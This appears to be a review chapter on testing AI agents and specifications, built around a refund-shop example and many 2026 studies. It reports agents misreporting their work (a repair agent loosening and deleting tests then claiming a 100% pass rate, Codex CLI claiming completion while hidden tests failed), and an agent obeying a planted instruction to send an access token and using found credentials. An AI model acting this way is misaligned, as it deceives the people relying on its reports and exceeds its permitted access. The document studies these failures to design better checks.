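Suppose a scenario ends with "Then the customer is refunded". Either of these step definitions would make the sentence run:

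```
# message check
step "the customer is refunded":
    if agent.last_message does not contain "Your refund has been sent": raise error

# money check
step "the customer is refunded":
    if payments.total_refunded_to(order.card) != order.price: raise error
```

They give the same result when everything goes well, but not otherwise:

| What the agent does | Message check | Money check |
|---|---|---|
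| Pays 40 euros and sends the standard message | pass | pass |
| Sends the standard message, but the payment fails | pass | fail |
| Pays 40 euros and writes "The money is back on your card" | fail | pass |
| Sends the standard message and queues the payment for tonight | pass | fail |

The message check passes an agent that announces a payment it never made, and fails one that paid but worded its message differently. The money check gets both cases right, but it also fails the agent that pays overnight, even though the owner might find an overnight payment acceptable.

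A programmer in a hurry may well check for the refund message instead of checking the payment records, because the message is on the screen and the records need special access. This shortcut often works in conventional software, since programmers usually make the message appear only after the payment succeeds. But a language model generates its own messages, so a refund message can appear whether or not the money moved.

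*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) scored 1,140 runs of agents that use tools. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. It concludes that tests of agents should check the tool calls and not the text. For the refund agent, that would mean checking that it sent an instruction to the payment system. The money check would also catch a failure after that step, since the payment system might reject the instruction.

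### Step definitions written by agents

Programmers have to write a new step definition for every new kind of sentence, so there is a strong incentive to let a model do it. In November 2026, Alcântara Júnior and colleagues presented BrinAI, a group of agents that writes step definitions for existing scenarios. It works in five stages:

1. A planning agent reads the scenario and the project's code, looks at how the project writes its other steps, and drafts a short plan.
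2. A second agent writes the complete file of step definitions.
3. Automatic checks confirm that each sentence matches exactly one definition and look for errors in the code's form.
4. Cucumber runs the scenario in an isolated copy of the project.
5. If a step fails, a correction agent reads the error log and proposes up to three repairs. A scoring procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats, with at most four attempts in total.

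In a test on 171 scenarios from open-source projects in Java, JavaScript and Ruby, BrinAI got every step to pass in 77 (45%) and some of the steps in another 42. The best baseline, a single prompt to a model, succeeded in 22 (13%). BrinAI cost about 10 cents per scenario, or 22 cents per success, while the baseline cost about half a cent per scenario, or 4 cents per success.

The baseline had only one attempt and never saw an error message, so the comparison doesn't show how much of BrinAI's advantage comes from its design and how much from trying again. BrinAI also ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model well behind today's best, and newer models would surely get more scenarios to run.

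But the fact that a scenario runs is weak evidence that it checks the right thing. The researchers had kept only scenarios that passed with their original step definitions, so the software already did what the sentences described. A file of empty step definitions, which check nothing, would have met the criterion for success in all 171 cases. BrinAI's correction cycle also stops at the first passing run, regardless of why it passed.

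Alcântara Júnior and colleagues recognise this problem. They also measured how many of the method calls in the original step definitions appeared in BrinAI's versions, and found an average of 39%. This figure is hard to interpret, because two programs can check the same thing in different ways. In one scenario, BrinAI's code for a step made only half of the original's calls but still checked that the expected link was present. In another, the original code created a bid of 100, while BrinAI moved this into a separate set-up routine and made the bid 200. A more direct test would be to break the software and see whether the steps fail, but the study didn't do this.

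Many Given and When steps produce nothing that a test could observe, so passing a test is little evidence that their code is correct. *Bridging Behavior and Implementation* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore evaluated the code without running the steps. Its system, AutoGlue, used GPT-5 mini to write code for 1,307 steps from eight Java projects, and the same model then compared each result with the code a person had written. The model rated 46% of the results directly usable, 35% in need of small repairs and 19% unusable. On a sample of 120, people mostly agreed with the model about which code was directly usable.

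The most common fault in the code that needed repairs was a missing action, which affected 18% of all the steps. In the refund file, the code for "an order for 40 euros that arrived 10 days ago" might create the order without backdating the delivery. The agent would then refund an order that arrived today, and every step would pass, but the shop still wouldn't know whether the agent handles a refund request on day 10 correctly.

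### Testing the checks on right and wrong programs

Finding out whether a check works requires running it on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) does this with 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. In each task, a coding agent receives a program and a requirement the program is supposed to meet, taken from the project's documentation and written in ordinary prose rather than Gherkin. The agent has to write test inputs, plus checks that can judge the program's behaviour on any input. It is told to treat the requirement as the standard, but not whether the program is correct.

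The researchers then ran the agent's checks on several programs:

- **A correct program**, which the checks should accept.
- **A violating program**, which breaks the requirement and which the checks should reject.
- **One or more valid alternatives**, which differ from the correct program only in ways the requirement leaves open. The checks should accept these too.

Zhong and colleagues call the checks faithful if they get all of these right. The violating program exposes checks that are too lenient. The valid alternatives are needed because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by writing checks that demand exactly what the correct program does. A refund check written that way would catch a missing payment, but it would also fail an agent that began its email with "Hi" when the stored example began with "Hello".

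To create the violating programs, Claude Opus 5 split the documentation into single requirements and wrote a program that broke each one. The program had to pass the project's own tests and still behave differently from the correct one on at least one input. A second model, GPT-5.6-sol, then voted three times on whether the program broke this requirement and no other, and a majority had to confirm it. A program that breaks only one requirement can serve as a valid alternative when testing the checks for neighbouring requirements. For example, a refund agent that pays correctly but doesn't send the email should fail the email check and pass the payment check. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 tasks and agreed with the models on 98%.

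One requirement from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, is that a certain method must return a copy of a chart and leave the original unchanged. The violating program returns a copy but also alters the original, so it passes a check that only confirms the result is a new object. The message check for refunds has the same weakness because it tests only one sign of success.

The agents did moderately well:

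| Agent's model | Rejected the violating program | Rejected a valid program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol caught the most violations but also rejected more valid programs than GLM-5.3, so the two were about equally faithful. A benchmark that counted only the violations caught would have ranked GPT-5.6-sol clearly first.

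When the checks missed a violation, the cause could have been weak checks or poor test inputs. The researchers therefore reran the missed cases, where possible, with inputs known to expose the fault. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the checks still accepted about three quarters of the violating programs, so the checks were too weak and more test inputs would not have helped much.

These percentages are upper limits on faithfulness, since checks that judged these few programs correctly might still misjudge others. But every violating program had passed the project's own tests, so the agents would probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs.

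### Checks that copy the program

In the main experiment, the program that the agents saw was always correct. Zhong and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks and showed the agents the violating program instead. The figures before each arrow are for the correct program, and those after it are for the violating one:

| Agent's model | Faithful | Rejected the violating program | Rejected the correct program |
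|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 68% → 39% | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% → 46% | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% → 21% | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 28% | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |

The agents' faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points even though the requirement hadn't changed. Their checks evidently depended heavily on the program they were working with.

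The agents went wrong in two ways. When a check failed on the program they had been shown, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the check was wrong, and they often ended up with checks that accepted the violation. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always correctly concluded that the program was wrong, and they detected almost as many violations as before. But their checks also enforced conditions that weren't in the requirement, so the checks often rejected the correct program, which the agents had never seen.

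This is worrying for anyone who lets one agent write both the code and its checks. Suppose a coding agent builds the refund shop's software and counts the 30-day refund period from the order instead of the delivery. It then writes a step definition for "an order that arrived 10 days ago" that creates an order placed 10 days ago. Every step passes, but the software refuses a refund to a customer who ordered 35 days ago and received the parcel only 14 days ago.

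Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests enforce this kind of mistake. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and had a model write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would fail if someone fixed the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite, revealing the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

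Test-writing tools make this worse by keeping a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault has to fail on the faulty code, so these tools discard the tests that would have helped. Charoosaei and colleagues could count such tests only because they kept the ones that still failed after the model ran out of attempts to repair them. BrinAI's correction cycle has a similar weakness. If the shop's software miscounts the days, a correct step definition will fail, and the correction agent will try to change it.

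A test that passes only on faulty code does most of its harm later, when someone fixes the fault. The test then fails, and a developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. After further changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed only on the faulty code.

The model in this study had only the code and the recent changes. A team with approved scenarios is better off because it also has a separate statement of what the software should do. But the agents in SpecGuardBench had such a statement and were told to follow it, and the faulty program still misled them.

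### Keeping the checks independent

SpecGuardBench suggests that it isn't enough to have one agent write the code and another write the checks. Its agents copied faulty programs that they had not written, so just reading the code misled them. Two copies of the same model may also misread a sentence in the same way. A separate author is more useful if it works from different information.

It may therefore help more to hide the code from whoever writes the checks, or to write the checks before any code exists. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 11 models to study 318 Java methods affected by real bugs. One method should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when they are stored in different formats. The buggy version returned "false" when it compared "abc" in two formats, and a model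 that saw this code wrote a test requiring "false".

The researchers then had the model describe in words what each method was meant to do, and write the tests from this description without the code. This produced fewer tests that enforced the buggy behavior and more that revealed the bug. Adding the description but leaving the code in the prompt did not prevent most of the harm.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, notes that a description derived from the code can inherit the bug. An approved scenario avoids this problem if the owner wrote or confirmed it before the software existed. Even then, a well-worded scenario doesn't guarantee good tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models caught more faults when they worked out the expected results from a plain-language description, but still too few to be reliable.

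Hiding the code also creates a practical problem, because a step definition has to call the shop's software and its author can't do that without knowing the functions' names. When Shi and colleagues cut AutoGlue off from the project's code, the number of directly usable step definitions fell from 603 to 474. A reasonable compromise would be to reveal the functions' names and the values they take and return, but hide the code inside them. The author of the money check needs to know that `total_refunded_to` takes a card and returns an amount, but not how the shop decides who gets a refund.

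As a final safeguard, people can review the step definitions. The owner can rarely do this, so a programmer has to, and should have the owner's sentence beside the code. Review matters most when an agent changes a failing check. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, examined 300 reports from an unsupervised system that wrote and repaired tests for a large business application. In one case, a test required a value to be exactly 5, and the repair agent changed it to accept almost any value. In another, the agent deleted a test it couldn't get to pass, and the final report gave a pass rate of 100%. Lee recommends that a person approve every change to what a test expects and every removal of a test.

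Agents can also cheat by special-casing the code to satisfy a test, but the agent in Lee's study weakened the tests and left the application unchanged. The owner would still see the same sentences and passing steps, so only someone who compared the old and new code would catch the change.

Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is of little use to reviewers here. A test that treats faulty behavior as correct runs the faulty lines as thoroughly as a good test does, and *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that coverage of buggy code does not necessarily show whether the tests will detect the bug.

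A better way to review a step is to use SpecGuardBench's method. The programmer makes the test payment system silently drop every payment and runs the refund scenario. The money check fails, but the message check may still pass, which shows that it misses lost payments. The programmer then restores the payments, changes the wording of the agent's messages and runs the scenario again. The message check now fails even though nothing is wrong. The owner can follow both tests without reading code and can say whether a step was right to fail.

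### Letting a model judge the sentence

Some teams skip the step definition and have a model judge from what happened whether a sentence such as "Then the customer is refunded" is true. No code can then check something other than what the sentence says, and the model can accept an email that doesn't contain the word "refund". But the model still has to interpret the sentence, and it does so again on every run.

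Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, tried this on a car's touchscreen system. Each test was one sentence describing where to go, what to do and what should happen. One agent used a picture of the screen to choose the next action, another found the right button, and a third checked the choice. A fourth compared the screen before and after the action and decided whether the system had behaved correctly. If a test ended in a bug report or an error, a stronger model repeated it.

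The system reached a verdict on 28 of 30 tests. It caught all five real faults but also reported faults in 8 of the 23 functions that worked. Half of these false alarms came from the models' mistakes, such as opening the wrong menu, and half from limits of the equipment, such as gestures it couldn't perform.

Catching five out of five faults is encouraging but doesn't prove much, since a system that catches only 55% of faults would catch all five about one time in twenty. The faults were also easy to see. Three came from a climate control that the researchers had switched off, and one was a black screen. A judge that looks only at the screen would be much less useful for refunds, because it would see the success message and make the same mistake as the message check. To avoid that, it would also need to see the payment records.

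Azevedo and colleagues also ran six of the tests five times each, using only the cheaper model. The result was correct in 24 of the 30 runs, including all five runs of the one test with a real fault to find. Their table shows that when they tested a Wi-Fi setting that worked, one run passed it, two reported a bug and two ended in errors. This contradicts their statement that runs which reached a verdict always agreed with each other.

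Repeated judging also costs money. Across the full set, tests cost an average of $4.64 each. BrinAI spent $0.22 for each set of step definitions that ran, and the shop could then rerun them for almost nothing.

In an earlier study, *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, Salva and Taguelmimt (2025) tested whether small models that a company can run on its own server are good enough for this work. They ran plain-language tests of websites 20 times with each of eight models. Only the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, did well at every part of the job, with an average accuracy of at least 98%. One test required the word "Course" to be "present 4 times". Some models interpreted this as exactly four and others as at least four, and the same model could switch readings between runs. A step definition might also contain the wrong reading, but it would be the same on every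 run, and a programmer could find the mistake.

Salva and Taguelmimt suggest accepting a model that succeeds at more than 93.32% of its tasks, a threshold borrowed from industrial quality control. This is too lenient for a long test. A model with an independent 93.32% chance of handling each step correctly completes a ten-step test only about 50% of the time (0.9332¹⁰). At 98% per step, it completes the test about 82% of the time.

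Models have improved a lot since then, and a well-designed system of judges can beat automatically written code. *SpecOps* (2026) used models to run and assess tests of other AI agents. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of real bugs a tester finds with the share of its reports that are correct, while test scripts written by a model scored 0.23. Much of this gap arose before any judging, because the scripts often failed to communicate with the agent they were testing.

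A system can also combine the two approaches. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh et al., 2026) had a model turn each plain-language expectation into an assertion, a condition in code that must be true. With GPT-4.1, 91% of these assertions compared the state of the website before and after an action. Such comparisons suit refunds, because "the customer is refunded" becomes a rule that the amount returned to the card must rise by the price of the item. A programmer can read that rule, test it on a broken payment system and keep it for later runs. The shop can use the model's judgement only for questions that are hard to put into code, such as whether the email explains the refund politely.

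## Whether agents given specifications build what was wanted

A specification is useful to the refund shop only if it changes what an agent does. It might help the agent pass more checks. Most researchers have measured this because a computer can easily count passed checks. But the owner wants acceptable work, and work that passes every check can still be unacceptable.

### Structured requirements and solved tasks

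Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests taken from the change that people made at the time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that engineers reviewed, and SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks.

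*WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) tested whether rewriting the request first helps. The WiseSpec system searches the project for relevant code and fills in a template with nine main headings. It then uses the template to write a program and a set of tests. If the program fails any test, WiseSpec looks for a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity in the requirements, revises them and tries again.

Tian compared WiseSpec with three coding agents on 100 tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench. Claude Code was the strongest of the three. In the table, a usable change is one that could be applied to the project's code at all:

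| Model and benchmark | Solved: Claude Code → WiseSpec | Usable changes: Claude Code → WiseSpec |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Lite | 36% → 39% | 72% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Verified | 46% → 51% | 77% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Pro | 24% → 35% | 84% → 100% |
| Qwen-Plus, Lite | 26% → 28% | 89% → 100% |
| Qwen-Plus, Verified | 33% → 37% | 80% → 98% |
| Qwen-Plus, Pro | 20% → 26% | 77% → 99% |

The abstract gives an average improvement of 13 percentage points, but that average includes comparisons with the two weaker agents. Against Claude Code alone, the average improvement is about 5 points. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code solved 53% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and WiseSpec solved 56%. If the sample was again 100 tasks, chance could easily explain that difference.

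Some of the gain may have little to do with requirements. Between 11% and 28% of Claude Code's changes were unusable, compared with at most 7% of WiseSpec's. Among usable changes, WiseSpec solved a clearly larger share in only one of the six comparisons (DeepSeek on Pro, 35% against 29%). Counting only usable changes is a little unfair to WiseSpec, because the tasks on which Claude Code produced nothing usable were probably harder. Still, WiseSpec also searches the code, runs tests and retries, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of better requirements.

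Other experiments suggest that the content of a request matters more than its form. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrote requests in a different style while keeping the same information, and found no significant effect in any of eight comparisons. Information about the desired behaviour, though, consistently helped agents fix bugs. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that models wrote better tests from a specification split into separate rules than from a short ticket alone, and that the improvement came from the added content rather than the splitting.

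There is even less evidence about whole teams. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) knew of no peer-reviewed study that had measured the effects of spec-driven development as a team practice. Their article, *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, develops concepts and proposes research, and they acknowledge that it relies mostly on talks, blog posts and tool documentation.

### Scenarios and tests as input

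Few trials seem to have tested Given-When-Then itself. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, included it among eight sets of instructions for a small open model. Under the Given-When-Then set, the agent had to turn each problem into two to four scenarios, including error cases, write a short script for any scenario that the existing tests didn't cover, and then make the scenarios pass one at a time. Across all eight sets, the model solved 61.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified at least once, more than it solved with any single set. Varied instructions therefore seem useful, but the combined figure doesn't show whether the scenarios helped.

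*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It removed parts of the specifications for five programming tasks and measured the effect on success and cost. The parts have the same names as those in Spec Kit's template, so the acceptance scenarios may well have been in Given-When-Then form. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals, so the true effect has a 90% chance of lying inside them under the study's statistical model.

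| Removed | Change in tasks solved (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance scenarios | −0.2 (−5.6 to +5.1) | +11.6% (−5.3% to +32.3%) |
| Functional requirements | −0.1 (−5.5 to +5.2) | −2.4% (−11.8% to +5.8%) |
| Everything except the user story | −1.9 (−7.4 to +3.6) | +29.7% (+5.1% to +58.7%) |

Removing the scenarios made no detectable difference to success, although the interval is wide enough to include a loss of five points. The clearest effect was on cost. Agents given only the user story solved about as many tasks but spent roughly 30% more, presumably because they had to work out details the specification would have provided. The increase ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another, so five tasks are too few for a reliable average.

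Showing a model the tests themselves has a much larger effect. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), the small model Phi-4 solved 23.6% of the programming problems on the first try without the tests and 54.7% with them. Telling models not to use the tests hardly reduced the benefit. But the study scored the models on these same tests, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the answers to them. OpenCoder-8B, another small model, solved 17.6% without the tests, about 30% when shown only some of them, and nearly 38% when shown them all.

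The tests that agents write for themselves seem less valuable. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote a new test file, yet it solved nearly as many problems as the best model. The tests that agents did write contained far more statements that printed values than statements that checked them.

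Mohsin and colleagues got better results by checking the agent's tests. Their system ran each test with and without the agent's change, and gave no credit to tests that passed both times. It solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 46.8% for a control that made eight attempts at each problem, and used about half as many steps. Without the run that left out the change, it solved 47.4%. A test evidently helps an agent more when it has been shown to detect the fault.

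### One rules file and four agents

Many teams also give agents a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, to read for every task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared agents with no such file, with one written by a model, and with one written by the project's developers. According to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the agents followed the instructions but didn't complete more tasks, and the files raised the cost of running the models by roughly 20%.

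In November 2026, Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, published an experiment on what happens when agents follow such a file. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which ran a DeepSeek model. They worked on small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control, with three tasks in a row for each application. Each agent worked under three conditions: without a file, with a 278-word file of rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri measured success with hidden tests written from the task descriptions before any agent ran:

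| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI's score fell because of one rule in the file, which required an idempotency key for any operation a client might repeat, such as a payment. The key is a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. Under the file's other rules, agents had to do exactly what the task asked and nothing more, and choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI required the key in places the tasks hadn't mentioned, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. The other three agents followed the task instead.

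Dhuri hadn't planned this conflict and considers Codex CLI's reading defensible. The low score is therefore poor evidence that the agent ignored its instructions, since it may have followed one of them too faithfully. The file had more than one reasonable reading, as "when" did for the practitioners who disagreed about it, and its author noticed this only after the agents had chosen one.

Dhuri also compared the agents' final messages with the test results. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that it had completed the task although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. These 11 steps came from only four applications, because a mistake in the first task carried over to the next two. After one of the steps, Codex CLI reported that all 17 tests passed, but the software passed only one of the three hidden tests. Codex CLI's statements about its own tests were true,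 and that message also mentioned the key. But the agent had written its new tests to match its own reading of the rules, so they passed even though that reading was wrong.

No other agent made such a claim in the main tasks. In a separate set of tasks, OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but the software failed all three hidden tests.

The experiment had little chance of showing that the rules file helped. Automated checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across all conditions, but Dhuri judged every one a false alarm, so there were no bugs for the file to prevent.

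Dhuri also tempted three of the agents to break rules, for example by planting an instruction to send an access token to another address. In three of the four kinds of temptation, a filter was in place to block forbidden requests. Agents tried to send one in 5 of 90 runs, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the filter blocked them. Because of a mistake in the experiment's script, Dhuri never tested these temptations with the filter off, either with or without the rules file, so the study can't show whether the file alone would have prevented violations. There was one hint that the file might help. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found, but it tried to use one in only one of five runs with the file.

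The refund shop can write "never send money to a card that did not pay" in a rules file, but it would be safer for the payment system to refuse such transfers as well.

### Changes that pass and changes that maintainers accept

The hidden tests in these experiments are only a stand-in for what people want. To find out how good a stand-in they are, the research organisation METR asked maintainers, the people responsible for open-source projects, to review agents' work. Developers propose changes to these projects by submitting pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them.

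For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68%.

METR adjusted for maintainers' inconsistency by dividing the share of each model's changes that maintainers would merge by that figure, 68%. A share of 34%, for example, counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

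Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem, some because they broke other code, and some that worked because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but the reason for many failures shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality alone.

These results don't show that agents are incapable of acceptable work, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models are much better, so the gap today may be different. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use, but METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the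 agents' changes to pass.

The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines. The human versions in an earlier METR comparison, in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, averaged more than 500. Larger changes give an agent more chances to do something that nobody tested.

### Tests that are too loose, too strict or missing

When a change passes its tests but maintainers reject it because it doesn't solve the problem, the tests were too loose. Stricter tests would have caught the failure, just as they would catch the agent that passes the refund scenario by paying every request.

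When requirements are vague, agents tend to write tests that pass but miss faults. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) compared agents' tests with those of the original developers and found that agents produced passing tests far more often than adequate ones. In 90% to 99% of the passing tests that missed faults, the requirement had left the starting state ambiguous or the expected result unstated. A better specification could therefore help an agent know what to check, even when it doesn't change the program.

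Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. These alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, which engineers had already reviewed once to remove such flaws.

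In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one request was for a diagram tool to show the types of a program's variables. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the request, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the request left out. One request described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Such tests are too strict if the standard is the written request, but the request was incomplete if the standard is what the maintainers wanted. In the refund shop, a hidden test for gift cards would fail an agent that had not been told about the gift-card policy, and the owner would need to correct the instructions rather than the test.

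OpenAI's audit and METR's study found opposite problems partly because they chose their samples differently. OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, which tends to reveal tests that reject good work. METR selected changes that had passed the tests, so it could find only bad work that the tests accepted. Neither study measures how often the tests are wrong overall.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later and broader audit by OpenAI, examined all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Human reviewers judged loose tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human check put the figure at 4.1%. Reviewers disagreed about how much a test should cover, even when they could see the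 answers.

These flaws also make trials of specifications harder to interpret. If a test requires an arbitrary function name, a clearer specification of what users want won't help an agent pass it. Models may also remember the published solutions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from the request alone. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the model recalled from the project's release notes. An agent that already knows the answer has little use for a specification, so experiments on famous projects probably underestimate how much specifications would help with private code.

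Finally, some qualities are never tested. A maintainer may reject correct code because nobody else could understand it. The owner of the refund shop might not notice such code until the return window changes and the next agent has to find every place that mentions 30 days. Automated checks can measure simple signs of quality, such as duplicated code, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the code is good enough.

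### What a specification costs

Giving an agent a specification can cost little. In Dhuri's experiment, the rules file added three cents to the 78-cent cost of running Claude Code on each set of three tasks. The experiment with user stories suggests that a specification can even reduce the total cost if it saves the agent from searching.

People's time is harder to save. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) notes that an agent can help draft a specification in minutes, but somebody still has to read it. One practitioner in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) expected that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". Review was already a bottleneck for many teams. Díaz and colleagues cite a report by the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, which associated adopting AI tools with 98% more merged pull requests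 and a 91% increase in review time.

Better specifications are weakly associated with better code. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* found a correlation of −0.18 between a project's specification score and its bugs per thousand lines of code. This may be because careful teams write both better specifications and better programs.

There is a good case for keeping specifications short. A longer specification didn't consistently lead to better software in *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026), where Kiro's was about 1,597 lines and Gemini's about 193. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, the AI sometimes silently dropped sections once a specification grew past a few pages. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a limit of 1,500 words or 15 minutes of reading. People are also more likely to notice a mistake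 in a document they can finish in one sitting.

But most experiments in which extra detail made little difference used existing projects, where the agent could already learn a lot from the code and its conventions. An agent can't work out from the code that the owner wants gift-card customers to receive store credit. A short specification should therefore concentrate on wishes that a capable stranger would probably guess wrong. *RealSWE* supports this, since a description of the desired behaviour helped agents most reliably. Asking people about concrete tests, as TiCoder does, is one easy way to find such wishes.

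*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes comparing levels of detail, from a one-sentence request to formal properties, by adding up the effort of specifying, generating, verifying and reworking, plus the effort lost when later changes make work useless. It offers no measurements, but suppose a one-sentence request takes the owner one minute to write and leads to 60 minutes of corrections. Six scenarios and a rule about gift cards take 20 minutes to write and lead to 15 minutes of corrections, while a table of all 32 situations takes 90 minutes and leads to five. The totals are 61, 35 and 95 minutes, so the middle option takes the least time.

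The answer changes if mistakes are expensive. If the errors remaining in the middle option also caused 2,000 euros to go to the wrong people, and the full table would prevent this, the owner should spend the extra hour.

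## What scenarios cannot say about an autonomous agent

The shop can test a program written by a coding agent and then run the same code for every customer. The refund agent has no fixed program and decides what to do each time a customer writes, so the shop has to specify the agent's own behavior. A Given-When-Then scenario describes one event and its result, but some of what people want from an agent doesn't fit that format, such as a ban that applies in every situation.

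### A ban without exceptions

The owner never wants to pay twice for the same return. The closest that Gherkin comes is an example:

```
Scenario: Second request for the same order
  Given an order for 40 euros that the shop refunded yesterday
  When the customer asks for a refund
  Then no money leaves the shop
```

An agent that passes a scenario has avoided one route to a double payment, but there are others. The payment system may send the money but time out before confirming it, so the agent tries again. A customer may write by both email and chat, and two copies of the agent may each pay. If there are six kinds of event, they can form 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of five, and a scenario tests one of them.

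Temporal logic, where □ means "always", can state the ban itself. For every order *o*, the rule is:

□(refund(o) ⇒ ○□¬refund(o))

In words, once the agent refunds an order, it never refunds that order again. This covers every sequence, but it is too strict. If a customer buys a kettle and a mug together and returns them on different days, the formula forbids the second refund. A better rule compares amounts of money for each item *i*:

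□(refunded(i) ≤ paid(i))

The customer can now return the mug later, and the rule also forbids paying 25 euros and then another 20 for a 40-euro kettle. A violation happens at a particular moment, so a program watching the payments can detect it immediately.

Property-based testing, which Kiro uses to try many random inputs, can also reveal violations of this rule. The generator would produce long sequences of requests, time-outs, partial returns and courier reports, and the test would compare the two amounts after every event. If a sequence of twelve events breaks the rule, the tool might shorten it to three: request, time-out, request. The test can find this fault only if the generator includes time-outs.

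This works better for ordinary code than for an AI agent. Thousands of conversations with a model are slow and expensive. Shortening a failed sequence is also unreliable, because the agent may pass the shorter version by luck. The shop can avoid both problems by putting the rule in the payment system:

```
before each refund for an item:
    if refunded(item) + amount > paid(item): refuse the payment
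```

The shop can test these two lines with a million random sequences overnight. The check and the payment have to happen as a single step, or two copies of the agent could both see that nobody has refunded the kettle and both pay. Some bans, such as "Never insult a customer", have no such line of code, so a person or a model has to judge each message.

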